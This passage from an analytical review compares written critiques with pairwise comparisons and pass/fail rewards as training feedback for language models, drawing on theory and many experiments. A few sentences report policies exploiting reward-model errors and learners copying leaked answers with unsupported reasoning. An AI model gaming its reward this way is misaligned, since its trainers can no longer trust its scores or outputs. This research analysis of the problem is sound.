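- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

The paper measures difficulty by the *transfer eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which each new attempt's reward is still uncertain after the feedback on all the earlier ones. Its main example is a problem with L steps and S possible choices at each step. The last column gives the dimension for five steps with ten choices each, ignoring constant factors.

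| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows as | Five steps, ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The full solution | Constant | 1 |

Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, learning from language is never harder than learning from rewards if the feedback distinguishes between hypotheses at least as well as the rewards do.

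The huge gap in the table is between critiques and an all-or-nothing reward, so it doesn't show that critiques beat comparisons. Finding one solution among 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so 17 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough. The all-or-nothing reward needs far more attempts because its answer is almost always a predictable "no". Suppose a judge can say which of two attempts stayed correct for longer, or that they tied. Testing the ten choices for a step in pairs finds the right one in at most five comparisons, so all five steps take at most 25. Comparisons would then be about as efficient as pointing out the first mistake, if the judge can follow the reasoning.

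The measure can also be infinite for a trivial problem, for example when the feedback states the best action but reveals nothing about other actions' rewards. The paper's algorithm, HELiX, relies on a language model to propose plausible hypotheses and score actions fairly. It outperformed ordinary step-by-step prompting on Battleship and Minesweeper, but it is still unknown whether models can propose hypotheses and score actions reliably on other tasks.

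Rare success also explains Song and colleagues' estimate that a learner with only rewards needs on the order of 1/ε attempts if a fraction ε of them succeed. To see why, suppose each success pushes one of the model's parameters by g and each failure contributes nothing. The average push is εg, while individual pushes have a standard deviation of about √ε × g, so the signal-to-noise ratio is √ε. Averaging N attempts raises the ratio to √(Nε), which reaches 1 when N = 1/ε.

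The proof assumes that all the attempts come from the starting model and that the policy is log-linear. This result is also about pass/fail rewards, which score two failed attempts as zero even though a judge may be able to tell which one is closer to working.

The strongest theoretical result for comparisons comes from Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, who prove that, with unlimited data, comparisons leave fewer possible reward functions than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. They assume a teacher who never errs and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In their setup, a comparison can rank any two sequences of behaviour, while a demonstration or correction provides information only about sequences with the same starting point.

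Comparisons mostly lose that advantage for language models, because trainers normally compare outputs for the same prompt. These comparisons can still rank two mediocre outputs, which demonstrations can't, but with unlimited data they would constrain the reward no more than corrections would. The order also changes when data are scarce. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because each one implies that the person prefers the demonstrated behaviour to every alternative. The analysis doesn't cover critiques.

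### Choosing and pooling comparisons

Defenders of comparisons can accept that each one carries little information but reply that trainers can choose the most informative ones. A label is most informative when the reward model can't predict which output is better. If the model gives one summary a 95% chance of being better, a label from an annotator who is right 82% of the time adds only about 0.065 bits, roughly a fifth of what it adds when the model puts the chance at 50%.

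In an example from Larian and colleagues, an agent in a simulated world must avoid lava. Randomly chosen comparisons between two routes taught the learner little because the routes rarely differed in whether they touched lava. When an algorithm chose the worlds and the comparisons, the learner made almost no serious mistakes in new layouts. However, that algorithm knew the true reward, which a trainer is trying to find out.

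Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, choose comparisons without knowing the reward. They estimate the uncertainty in the reward model's scores, pick a response that is probably the best, and pair it with either another strong response or one that makes the outcome of the comparison especially uncertain. A setting controls the balance between the two. They estimate uncertainty only in the network's final layer, which keeps the extra computation small.

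They tested it on a 70-million-parameter model, with another reward model in place of human annotators. The table shows how often the trained reward model predicted choices it hadn't seen in training.

| Comparisons used for training | Random pairs | Chosen pairs, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.7% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 63.5% |

All five settings beat random pairs in both tests, so the benefit is probably real, but the table makes it look larger by showing only the best setting. The random-pair model also did slightly worse with more data, which suggests that chance or poor training affected the results. Cercola and colleagues note that in the 2017 experiments with games and simulated robots, choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed sometimes made the results worse.

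Another reply is that a reward model pools thousands of comparisons. Scheurer and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter reward model matched annotators' choices 53% of the time after training on 100 comparisons, 67% after 1,000 and 73% after 5,000. If annotators are right 82% of the time, even a perfect reward model would match only 82% of their choices. If the model's errors are also independent of the annotators', matching 73% of their choices means it picked the better summary 87% of the time, more often than a single annotator. The estimate is too high if the model learned mistakes that the annotators share.

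At 0.31 bits each, 5,000 comparisons carry at most about 1,560 bits, or less than 200 bytes. Presumably this is enough because the model had already learned a lot about summaries from ordinary text and only needed the labels to learn which qualities people prefer. Where the labels come from also matters, since the same model trained on 90,000 comparisons from the earlier OpenAI summarisation project matched only 69% of these annotators' choices.

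Pooling many comparisons addresses the objection that one comparison is too little to learn from. But trainers can pool critiques too, for example by training a model to predict them, so pooling doesn't make comparisons better than critiques.

### What each kind of feedback costs

Critiques take longer to give than comparisons, so they need to carry more information to be as useful per second of work. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators took 61.5 seconds on average to compare two summaries, and about three times as long to criticise one. If a comparison provides 0.31 bits, a critique has to provide about 0.92 useful bits to match that rate. This is slightly less than the 1.0 bits that the type of fault alone could provide under generous assumptions. A critique could therefore provide more information per second than a comparison, but only if the learner can use most of what it contains.

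In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how long it takes to collect people's reasons for their judgements and how much those reasons help predict their other judgements. Annotators chose between two chatbot replies or declared them equal, then watched a replay of their own activity and explained their decisions aloud. Collecting the explanations took roughly five times as long per item as recording the original judgements. The researchers then gave language models up to eight of a person's past judgements, with or without the explanations, and had them predict that person's other judgements, a task where guessing would be right a third of the time.

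| What the model saw | Judging harmlessness | Judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Past judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgements and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |

These gains are small for the extra work involved. But spending the time on more judgements might not have helped either, at least with this method. When He and colleagues went from four examples to eight, accuracy averaged over all the kinds of data they tried rose by 0.3 points for harmlessness and not at all for helpfulness. The models in the experiment are now several generations old, and newer ones might learn more from both.

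Annotators can also give reasons in little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare two long responses to difficult questions about a document, which took 419 seconds on average. When annotators also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked boxes to explain why, it took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. They had to read both responses carefully anyway, and ticking boxes is faster than writing. If the comparison itself carries around 0.3 bits, the extra 36 seconds only need to add about 0.03 bits to provide as much information per second as the comparison.

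It is harder to say how much the highlights add. Annotators agreed moderately on which response was better, but hardly ever marked exactly the same passages for the same reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily disagreement, since annotators weren't asked to mark every fault and might well endorse each other's highlights. A learner that treated every unmarked passage as acceptable would still draw many wrong conclusions.

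Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the kind of feedback from which the learner expects to gain the most information, and note that the choice can easily account for demands such as people's time. In their simulated navigation tasks, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning it. Critiques might also be most useful early, but the experiment didn't include language. No one appears to have measured how much annotator time either comparisons or critiques take per useful bit of information. That would require recording both the time spent and how far each answer narrowed what the learner considered possible.

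## Experiments in which people wrote the feedback

A fair test of critiques against comparisons would have the same people give both kinds of feedback on the same outputs. It would then train the same starting model on each kind, using amounts of feedback that took equal annotator time, and have other people judge the results. None of the main experiments with human-written feedback does all of this. Most date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so their absolute scores are mainly of historical interest. The differences between kinds of feedback within an experiment are more likely to hold for current models, although these are much better at using critiques.

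### Labels and free text from the same conversations

In 2022, Xu and colleagues collected good/bad labels, free-text comments, fault types and corrections for the same chatbot replies. People proposed 1,108 tasks, such as choosing gravel for a driveway, and crowdworkers worked through them with a chatbot. The researchers then trained two chatbots of about three billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different parts of this feedback. In new conversations, people judged each reply and rated the whole conversation out of five.

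| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2: good replies | Rating | SeeKeR: good replies | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 3.09 | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| Free text | 37.0% | 3.22 | 51.3% | 3.55 |
| Good/bad labels, used to choose among candidate replies | 36.1% | 3.00 | 53.7% | 3.55 |
| Good/bad labels, used by DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 3.07 | 55.5% | 3.48 |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 3.37 | 52.2% | 3.47 |
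| Corrections to whichever part failed | 42.0% | 3.35 | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| The same corrections plus labels, used by DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 3.38 | 59.1% | 3.73 |

For each possible next token, the DIRECTOR network outputs the usual probability and an estimate of whether the token belongs in a good reply. The chatbot combines the two as it writes, so the labels influence every word.

Labels used this way produced a higher share of good replies than free text did, by 0.8 percentage points on BlenderBot 2 and 4.2 on SeeKeR. This is evidence only about good/bad labels, since nobody compared two replies. The free text was also at a disadvantage because the researchers simply trained the chatbot to reproduce people's comments, much as in forward prediction. They acknowledge that a better method might get more out of the comments. There was also less text to learn from, since people labelled 38,523 replies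 in the first round of training data but judged only 18,655 of them bad enough to need a comment.

The choice of measure may also favour labels. One measure was whether a reply is good, which is nearly the same question the labellers had answered, so DIRECTOR trained on something very close to the test. On the conversation ratings, free text scored slightly higher than DIRECTOR's labels for both chatbots. The differences are small, but they make it hard to say which signal is better.

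Both chatbots in the last two rows of the table write a search query and then use the results in a reply, so a bad reply can come from a failure at either stage. People's corrections addressed the stage that had failed, so the researchers could train that stage. For SeeKeR, the share of replies with a bad search query fell from 11.9% to 8.6%. Naming the fault therefore helped partly because it told people which correction to give. Adding the labels improved both chatbots further, which suggests that the labels and corrections contained different information.

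The crowdworkers were paid to give all this feedback. Xu and colleagues warn that ordinary users might lose interest if a chatbot kept asking them for details. Labels or casual remarks might then be the only feedback available in large amounts.

### Comparisons and critiques of the same posts

Scheurer and colleagues collected comparisons, critiques and ideal summaries for the same 5,000 Reddit posts, so they could train on each kind of feedback separately. Other people then ranked the resulting summaries of 698 new posts alongside human-written ones. The table gives each method's win rate against the human-written summaries, counting ties as half a win.

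| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% | Not included |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on that model's unimproved summaries | 27.3% | Not included |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| ILF | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Comparisons, with best-of-64 | Above 31.3% | 45.1% |
| ILF and comparisons, with best-of-64 | Not included | 50.8% |

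This paper found that comparisons with best-of-64 beat every fine-tuning method, including ILF, at every size of training set. ILF did better than other kinds of fine-tuning, and combining ILF with comparisons did better than using either alone. People sometimes summarise the paper as showing that learning from critiques beats learning from comparisons, but the opposite was true for ILF on its own.

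Win rates from the two evaluations are also not directly comparable. The same ILF summaries won 31.3% of the time in the first and 36.0% in the second, because different people judged them against different competing summaries. In the second evaluation, the combination won 50.8% of the time, 14.8 points more than ILF. Comparing that result with ILF's win rate from the first evaluation would overstate the improvement as 19.5 points.

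The win rates have standard errors of just under two points, so some of these gaps are much more reliable than others. If the win rates are independent, the 9.1-point lead of comparisons over ILF is about 3.5 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The combination's 5.7-point lead over comparisons is about 2.1 standard errors. ILF's lead over fine-tuning on human-written summaries is one standard error in the first evaluation and a quarter of one in the second, so it's safer to say that ILF matched that method than that it beat it.

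Comparisons outperformed critiques even though they took about a third as much annotator time for the same number of items. At the average times the researchers measured, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours and 5,000 critiques take about 253.

Critiques from different people can have different effects. In a 2022 report, Scheurer and colleagues found that ILF with only 100 critiques beat the instruction-tuned GPT-3, but in their 2023 experiment, ILF with the same number did worse than that model. The researchers had written the 2022 critiques themselves, and often stated what the improved summary should include. The annotators hired in 2023 wrote more varied critiques, and the researchers suspect that this explains much of the difference.

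### Best-of-64 as a stand-in for reinforcement learning

The comparison-trained system wrote 64 summaries of each post, while ILF wrote one, so the comparison-trained system takes much more compute to run. The experiment also doesn't show how the two kinds of feedback compare when each model gets a single attempt, which many developers would want to know. Full RLHF would have allowed that comparison, because reinforcement learning uses the reward model to train the policy itself.

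Scheurer and colleagues substituted best-of-N for reinforcement learning because it is often competitive. That is a reasonable basis for guessing how good an RLHF model's summaries would have been, but the guess could be wrong in either direction. Reinforcement learning can move a policy further than choosing among 64 samples does, which might have produced better summaries or might have led the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that 5,000 comparisons contain enough information to beat ILF when computation is plentiful, but weaker evidence about RLHF.

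The starting models also differed. Best-of-64 chose among summaries by the instruction-tuned GPT-3, while ILF fine-tuned the plain version. This matters because fine-tuning plain GPT-3 on the instruction-tuned model's *unimproved* summaries already raised the win rate from 22.5% to 27.3% (second row of the table). That gain, made without any critiques, is more than half of ILF's 8.8-point lead over the instruction-tuned model.

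The same problem affects the combination. It used the same reward model as comparisons alone but replaced the instruction-tuned model with the ILF model, so some of the 5.7-point gain may have come from fine-tuning on summaries of any kind. Checking this would have required running best-of-64 on the model fine-tuned on unimproved summaries, which the researchers didn't do.

A less serious concern is that the reward model was trained as a yes/no classifier instead of in the usual way. It correctly predicted people's choices 73.4% of the time, compared with 71.8% for a standard reward model of the same size, with standard errors of about two points. The difference in training therefore probably had little effect on the result.

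The reward model also chose better refinements than the language model that ILF had used. Its choice beat a random refinement 63% of the time, compared with 56% for the language model's choice. A trainer with both comparisons and written feedback could therefore use the reward model to choose refinements for fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model would not need to generate 64 samples for each summary.

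### How much the critiques contributed

A refinement can be better than the draft simply because the model had a second try. Scheurer and colleagues checked for this by having people rank several kinds of rewritten summaries against the original drafts.

| How the model rewrote the draft | Win rate against the draft |
|---|---|
| Without a critique | 59.4% |
| With a critique | 63.9% |
| With a critique, choosing the best of five | 69.1% |

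If rewriting had no effect, the win rate would be 50%. Asking for an improvement without saying what was wrong added 9.4 points, including the critique added another 4.5, and choosing among five attempts added 5.2. The critique accounts for some of the last gain, since the model chose the refinement that seemed to use it best, but about half of the total improvement required no human feedback.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 to critique a draft itself and then write the refinement. In the second evaluation, this model's summaries won 26.1% of the time, ten percentage points below ordinary ILF. Scheurer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning two tasks at once, and think that a better model or more data might have changed the result.

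A second round of ILF helped a little. One model trained on 200 refinements of the original model's summaries. Another also used 200 refinements, but after it had trained on the first 100, the rest were based on new critiques of its own summaries. People preferred the second model 53.2% of the time, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Critiques of a model's current mistakes should be more useful than further critiques of old ones, but a difference this small is only weak evidence of that.

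### Critiques against finished programs

Chen and colleagues tested ILF on short programming tasks that a 6.1-billion-parameter model had failed in all 30 of its attempts. Such tasks suit critiques well because a critique can lead to a program the model would not have found by itself. Best-of-N can't return a correct program when every sample is wrong, however good the reward model is.

A second copy of the model used people's critiques to make 78 successful repairs. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on these repairs and tested it on 100 other tasks.

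| Programs used for fine-tuning | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions supplied with the tasks | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, using its own critiques | 25% | 59% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| ILF | 36% | 68% |

The abstract of the 2024 journal version by Chen and colleagues gives the improvement as 22% to 36%. The 22% baseline is the score of the model fine-tuned on reference solutions, and that fine-tuning had made single attempts worse. The gain over the model before fine-tuning is ten percentage points, which is still large for 78 examples.

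ILF's three-point lead over training on human repairs is less convincing. A gap that size could easily be chance with only 100 test tasks, and ILF used more human work. The copy of the model that generated its repairs had been trained on people's critiques and repairs for 44 other tasks, which were not in the training data of the model trained on human repairs.

The poor result for reference solutions suggests another explanation for ILF's success. The original model found more of the reference solutions improbable than it did the repairs, so they may have been harder to learn from. The summaries show a similar pattern, since GPT-3 gave refinements a higher probability than human-written summaries. Part of ILF's advantage over demonstrations may therefore come from training a model on text close to what it would already write. The critique makes such text available, but any method that corrects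 a model's own outputs would have the same advantage. (The explanation isn't complete. Fine-tuning on refinements moved GPT-3 further from its starting point than fine-tuning on human-written summaries did, which surprised Scheurer and colleagues.)

Human critiques were much better than those of InstructGPT, the best model Chen and colleagues used as a critic. On average, human critiques had 69 words and addressed 1.8 bugs, while InstructGPT's had 24 words and addressed 1.1. InstructGPT sometimes praised a broken program or commented on something irrelevant. It also wrote the repairs in its version of the experiment, so the 11-point difference in the table reflects both its critiques and its repairs. Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and model critics to narrow as models improved.

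The paper's main results don't include a model trained on comparisons, so they don't directly test whether critiques are better than preferences. The paper mentions a related attempt at Anthropic, in which a model was prompted with written feedback to produce new responses, crowdworkers ranked them, and a preference model was trained on the rankings. For code, this reportedly worked no better than just prompting the model with the feedback.

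The human work was also expensive. A critique and a repair together took 27 minutes on average and cost $23. The 195 sets that the researchers kept therefore took about 88 hours, slightly more than all 5,000 comparisons of summaries.

### Short remarks to a robot

Critiques need not take longer than comparisons. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), ten people taught a robot arm how they wanted it to pick up a spoon near a pan on a stove. They either watched two movements and chose the better one, or watched one movement and typed a remark such as "move farther from the stove". Everyone answered 20 questions with each method, and half of them started with comparisons.

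The researchers turned each remark into comparisons. Their system represents a movement as a list of numbers, φ, and a remark as another list, ψ. Adding the two gives an imaginary movement that has improved in the way the person asked. The reward model r then learns from the Bradley–Terry model that the person prefers it to the original:

P(improved movement preferred) = σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ))

The remark also implies something about what the person chose not to mention. Someone who talks about the stove when they could have asked for more speed probably cares more about the stove at that moment. The system therefore compares the imaginary movement with those that other remarks would have produced:

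P(this improvement preferred to another) = σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ + ψ′))

Here ψ′ stands for a different remark. One remark can yield several comparisons this way. When a program simulated the user, the reward model learned faster from both kinds together than from either alone.

In the survey afterwards, people scored the language method 23.9% higher on average. They also rated the robot's best movement after every five questions, and these ratings were higher with language over the whole session (p < 0.05). Each language question took 11.3% less time, even including the typing, because people had only one movement to watch. Nine of the ten people called the language method time-efficient, and one called comparisons time-efficient. But eight found comparisons convenient, against six for language.

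This is the reverse of the result for Reddit summaries, where a critique took three times as long as a comparison. Someone speaking to the robot says a few words about one obvious quality, whereas someone critiquing a summary has to check it against the post and work out its most important fault. Critiques are likely to add little time when looking at the output takes most of the time and the fault is easy to describe.

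The researchers also prepared the system for what people would talk about by training it before the experiment on 321 movements and several hundred sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success in picking up the spoon. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be expected to understand remarks about objects missing from that training. They also picked the pairs for comparison at random, although a learner can often get more from pairs chosen to be informative. The result is encouraging but far from settled, because there were only ten users and they knew which method they were using.

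### Marked passages against choices between two responses

In a December 2025 experiment with text, CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators mark the passages they liked or disliked in two long answers to the same question, explain why, and then choose the better answer. On average, the annotators disliked 4.7 passages per answer and liked 0.5.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that had written the answers, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time from left to right. Each version and the next formed a preference pair, with the later version marked as preferred. The researchers trained copies of the model on different sets of pairs, and four people made 263 comparisons of their answers to 40 new questions.

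| Pairs used for training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Annotators' choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and the same answer with one passage rewritten | 1525 |
| Original answer and the fully rewritten answer | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewriting | 1634 |

A lead of 169 points over the model trained on ordinary choices implies that people would prefer the model trained on every step about 73% of the time. Because there were so few judgements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 81%, so it is fairly clear that people prefer this model, but not by how much. The additional pairs explain little of the lead, since the model still scored 1620 when trained on 277 of the 1,303 steps, the same number of pairs as the other methods had.

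This is the most favourable result for detailed feedback in a direct test against comparisons, and the marking added only 9% to the annotators' time. But the small number of pairs probably influenced the result. Scheurer and colleagues' reward model was barely better than chance after 100 comparisons and had improved a great deal by 5,000. CH-Wang and colleagues trained on 277 pairs, and comparisons may be near their weakest at that number. An automatic judge rated the model trained on ordinary choices only 21 points above the untrained one.

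The experiment also lacks a version in which the model rewrote its answers without seeing the feedback. Rewriting without feedback produced about half of the improvement in the Reddit summaries, and a model from 2024 should be better at it than GPT-3 was. Some of the 169 points might therefore come from rewriting alone. CH-Wang and colleagues mention that they had not yet tried replacing the human feedback with a model's.

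The two sides also started from slightly different models, because the versions that learned from rewrites were fine-tuned on the fully rewritten answers before preference training and the version that learned from choices was not. This probably matters little, since fine-tuning on the rewrites alone gave a rating of 1377, no better than without training. The training method mattered more. DPO sometimes caused the model to degenerate when each pair differed by only one small edit, so the researchers used a variant designed for very similar pairs.

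### Comments as training data for reward models

A reward model can also learn from written feedback without anyone rewriting an output. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract yes/no judgements from the comments people had written for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. A comment that some code would be better with notes beside the changed lines might become "includes inline comments: no". Unlike ordinary good/bad labels and comparisons, these judgements include a reason. The reward model then learned to predict whether a response meets a stated requirement.

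The language model extracted 1.2 million judgements from the written feedback, and the researchers kept about 100,000, mainly by requiring that all the annotators of a response had raised a similar point. This filter removes individual quirks and mistakes, but also anything important that only one person noticed. In a small check, at least two of three people agreed with 88.9% of the extracted judgements.

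Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained this way can outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on the same prompts and responses. Their best results were 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, the highest on JudgeBench's public leaderboard in September 2025. Users can also tell the reward model which requirement to judge, which they can't do with a model trained on plain comparisons.

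Both sides of the comparison used the same responses, but the side with written feedback took more human effort because up to three people had also commented on each response. Wang and colleagues also used their method to train a 32-billion-parameter policy, which matched or beat o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on three general tests. Because those are now old models from other companies, the result is weak evidence about which kind of feedback was responsible.

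## Experiments with model-written, simulated or logged feedback

Newer training methods need far more critiques than people could write. One of Song and colleagues' puzzle experiments ran for about 616 training steps with 256 first attempts per step, or roughly 158,000 attempts in total. If people critiqued every attempt and spent three minutes on each critique, as the annotators of Reddit summaries did, that one run would take them nearly 8,000 hours. Most later experiments therefore get their feedback from a language model, a program or a log of old conversations.

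A critic much larger than the learner is also better at the task, and its critiques can pass on some of that ability, which changes what the experiments measure. Suppose a large model criticises summary C of the flatmate post by writing out the summary it would have preferred. A small model that copies that summary will improve, but the trainer could have achieved the same thing without critiques by fine-tuning the small model on the large one's summaries. A hint that contains the decisive step of a proof has the same problem to a lesser degree.

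Leakage is harmless if the trainer only wants a better small model. But it biases experiments in favor of critiques over binary preferences, because a large model passes on much less of its knowledge by choosing between two outputs than by writing a critique. It also limits what the results imply for the most capable models, which have no stronger model to learn from.

### Critiques and preferences from the same model

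One way to reduce this problem is to get both kinds of feedback from the same model. Xu and colleagues did this in 2023 when they compared their method, CUT, with DPO. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored and criticised four responses to each instruction. For DPO, they paired the four responses in every possible way, used the scores to pick the better one in each pair, and dropped ties, which gives up to six pairs per instruction. CUT learned from GPT-4's critiques of the same responses.

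With 1,000 instructions, CUT beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 37.54 points for one starting model and 23.04 for another. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 rates a model's answers above those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model. DPO did slightly better on ARC and HellaSwag, two tests in which a model ranks given answers instead of writing its own. Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO has an advantage on such tests because it learns from rankings.

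The size of CUT's lead is hard to trust. CUT did badly with UltraFeedback's original critiques, which tended to praise the responses, so the researchers had GPT-4 write new ones, instructing it to reply "perfect" or say exactly what was wrong. DPO's preferences still came from the original scores, so only CUT got feedback designed for its method.

The DPO baseline also looks weak. The paper's other experiments start from Llama 2 13B and its chat version, which scored 81.09% on AlpacaEval before any of this training. If the chat version was one of the two starting models here, a lead of at least 23 points means DPO scored below 77%, so training on preferences made the model worse. That would suggest a problem with the DPO run more than with preferences in general.

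GPT-4 both wrote the critiques and judged the results, and it may have favoured longer answers. For example, when a user asked for help with handwriting, the DPO model asked what they wanted to work on, while the CUT model gave ten tips. A later version of AlpacaEval corrects for length. Xu and colleagues say that a fair comparison is hard because the two kinds of data differ in format and may differ in quality.

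### Critiques against a pass/fail reward

Song and colleagues tested two methods with their 8-billion-parameter learner and 235-billion-parameter critic. RLTF-SD trains the learner on second attempts, and RLTF-FM trains it to predict critiques. The table shows how often the learner's first attempt was right, with no critic available. DAPO and DeepMath are sets of training problems.

| Test | Before training | Reward only | Reward only, but with critiques between attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
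|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (trained on DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (trained on DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 (trained on DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

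The first three tests are puzzles. In Knights and Knaves, the model works out from people's statements who always lies and who always tells the truth. With 200 test puzzles of each kind, a gain of more than 40 points is too large to be chance. The gains in mathematics are much smaller, and the best result on AIME is about one extra correct answer. Song and colleagues note that the gains were largest where the test problems closely resembled the training problems.

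The puzzles also suit critiques because the reward provides so little to learn from. The reward-only baseline, GRPO, learns nothing when all eight attempts at a puzzle fail. If each attempt at Binary Matrix has a 0.1% chance of success, all eight fail 99% of the time. On Shortest Path, which asks for a route through a grid, the model trained only on rewards got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid. Its score of 38.5% is therefore probably the share of grids that have no route.

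This baseline is a scalar reward. Human comparisons could have done better, because a judge can still rank attempts that all get a reward of zero. Ranking eight failed attempts could provide up to log₂(8!), or 15.3, bits of information. The 235-billion-parameter model that wrote the critiques could also have made these comparisons.

The researchers also trained the model to write stories, using prompts from LitBench, a dataset with 43,000 pairs of stories and people's preferences between them. Other models scored the writing out of ten. On LitBench's test prompts, the average score was 6.8 with rewards only, 8.8 with RLTF-SD and 8.4 with RLTF-FM. On WritingBench, which covers many other kinds of writing, the averages were 5.9, 6.7 and 6.4, respectively. Although LitBench includes human preferences, Song and colleagues list no baseline that learns from them.

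### How much of the critic's ability reaches the learner

RLTF-SD did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500 when Song and colleagues limited the critiques to whether the previous answer was correct. But this control removes both the explanation of the learner's mistake and the critic's own solution, so it can't show which of them helped.

Some of the critiques contained the solution. The critic was told to give "concrete, actionable hints" but was not told to withhold the answer. In one Shortest Path example, the learner answered "infeasible", and the critique listed every cell on the way to the destination. The learner followed that route in its second attempt. In a mathematics example, the learner had added two numbers incorrectly, and the critique gave the correct total, which was the answer to the problem.

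A Knights and Knaves critique revealed less. It listed the assumptions the learner hadn't justified and suggested testing the alternatives. The learner's second attempt ended with the right answer, but none of its 14 steps derived it. This attempt would still count as a success under a pass/fail reward, so RLTF-SD would train the model to imitate the answer along with reasoning that doesn't support it.

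Scores on second attempts give some idea of how much the critic helped. Before any training, one critique raised the learner's MATH500 score from 37.6% to 58.3%, higher than either RLTF method achieved on first attempts after training on DAPO. On Shortest Path, a critique made no difference before training. After reinforcement learning with critiques between attempts, the model had learned to use the critic's directions but not to find a route without them. It solved 83.6% of the grids on its second attempt, but still only 38.4% on its first.

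The RLTF models learned to find routes, since they solved 83% and 90.5% of the grids without a critic. It's unclear whether they needed critiques to learn this, because the baselines don't include fine-tuning the learner on the larger model's own solutions, which might have worked as well.

Experiments with CUT show roughly how much a strong critic matters. When GPT-4 criticised the Llama 2 chat model's responses to 1,000 instructions, training on those critiques raised the model's AlpacaEval score by 8.7 points. Xu and colleagues then trained a copy of the same chat model on 5,000 of GPT-4's judgements and used it as the critic. Training on its critiques of responses to another 1,000 instructions raised the score by 4.2 points, about half as much. The smaller critic often made mistakes, so some of the difference may be due to accuracy instead of leakage. One version, trained with extra reasoning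 and mathematics examples, produced judgements like "The original answer 100 is incorrect. The correct answer should be 100."

*LANPO* (2025) combines language feedback with numerical rewards and aims to make the feedback "leakage-free". Its baseline was GRPO, which uses a scalar reward, as RLTF's baseline did. The average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 42.8% with GRPO to between 44.3% and 44.7% with LANPO, depending on the feedback. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 62.3% to as much as 64.9%. These gains are modest, but they suggest that leakage isn't the only reason language feedback helps.

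### Written feedback for training a reward model

Ye and Benton tested whether an expert's comments add anything to the expert's scores. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.1, as the expert, discussed each story's merits and then scored it out of 100. The reward model was another copy of Qwen3-8B. They trained one version of it to reproduce the expert's whole assessment and another to predict only the score. Both versions were trained on 20,000 assessments at the start and 10,000 more at each update.

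The policy trained with the first reward model did as well as one trained directly on the expert's scores. The policy trained with the score-only reward model began exploiting errors within 200 training steps of every update, so the expert rated its stories lower. A third version, which learned from the comments without the scores, started with far less data (3,000 assessments) and closed about 80% of the gap between the untrained policy and the best achievable one. The full assessments did no better with the same amount of data, so the comments evidently conveyed most of the information in the scores.

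However, the first and third reward models write out their reasoning before scoring a story, while the score-only model doesn't. Some of the benefit may come from that reasoning, as with other reward models that write critiques. A fairer baseline would let the score-only model reason too, and reward it for matching the expert's score.

Leakage matters less in this experiment because the aim is to transfer the expert's judgement to the reward model. But a human expert would find the workload harder, since even the lightest version needs 3,000 long assessments before policy training begins. The researchers ran each method only once or twice, and the expert whose feedback trained the reward model also judged the final stories.

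Simpler methods, which used the feedback only through prompts, did much worse. Putting examples or a rubric in the reward model's prompt closed at most about 35% of the gap. When Claude Haiku 4.5 planned alignment experiments, rubrics based on the expert's feedback closed about 35%, less than the 39% closed by the original grading prompt. Using feedback to rewrite the policy's prompt did not help with stories and closed 25% of the gap for research plans. It made no difference whether the expert's feedback in the prompt covered random outputs or those that were hardest for the reward model to score.

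### Simulated feedback in control tasks

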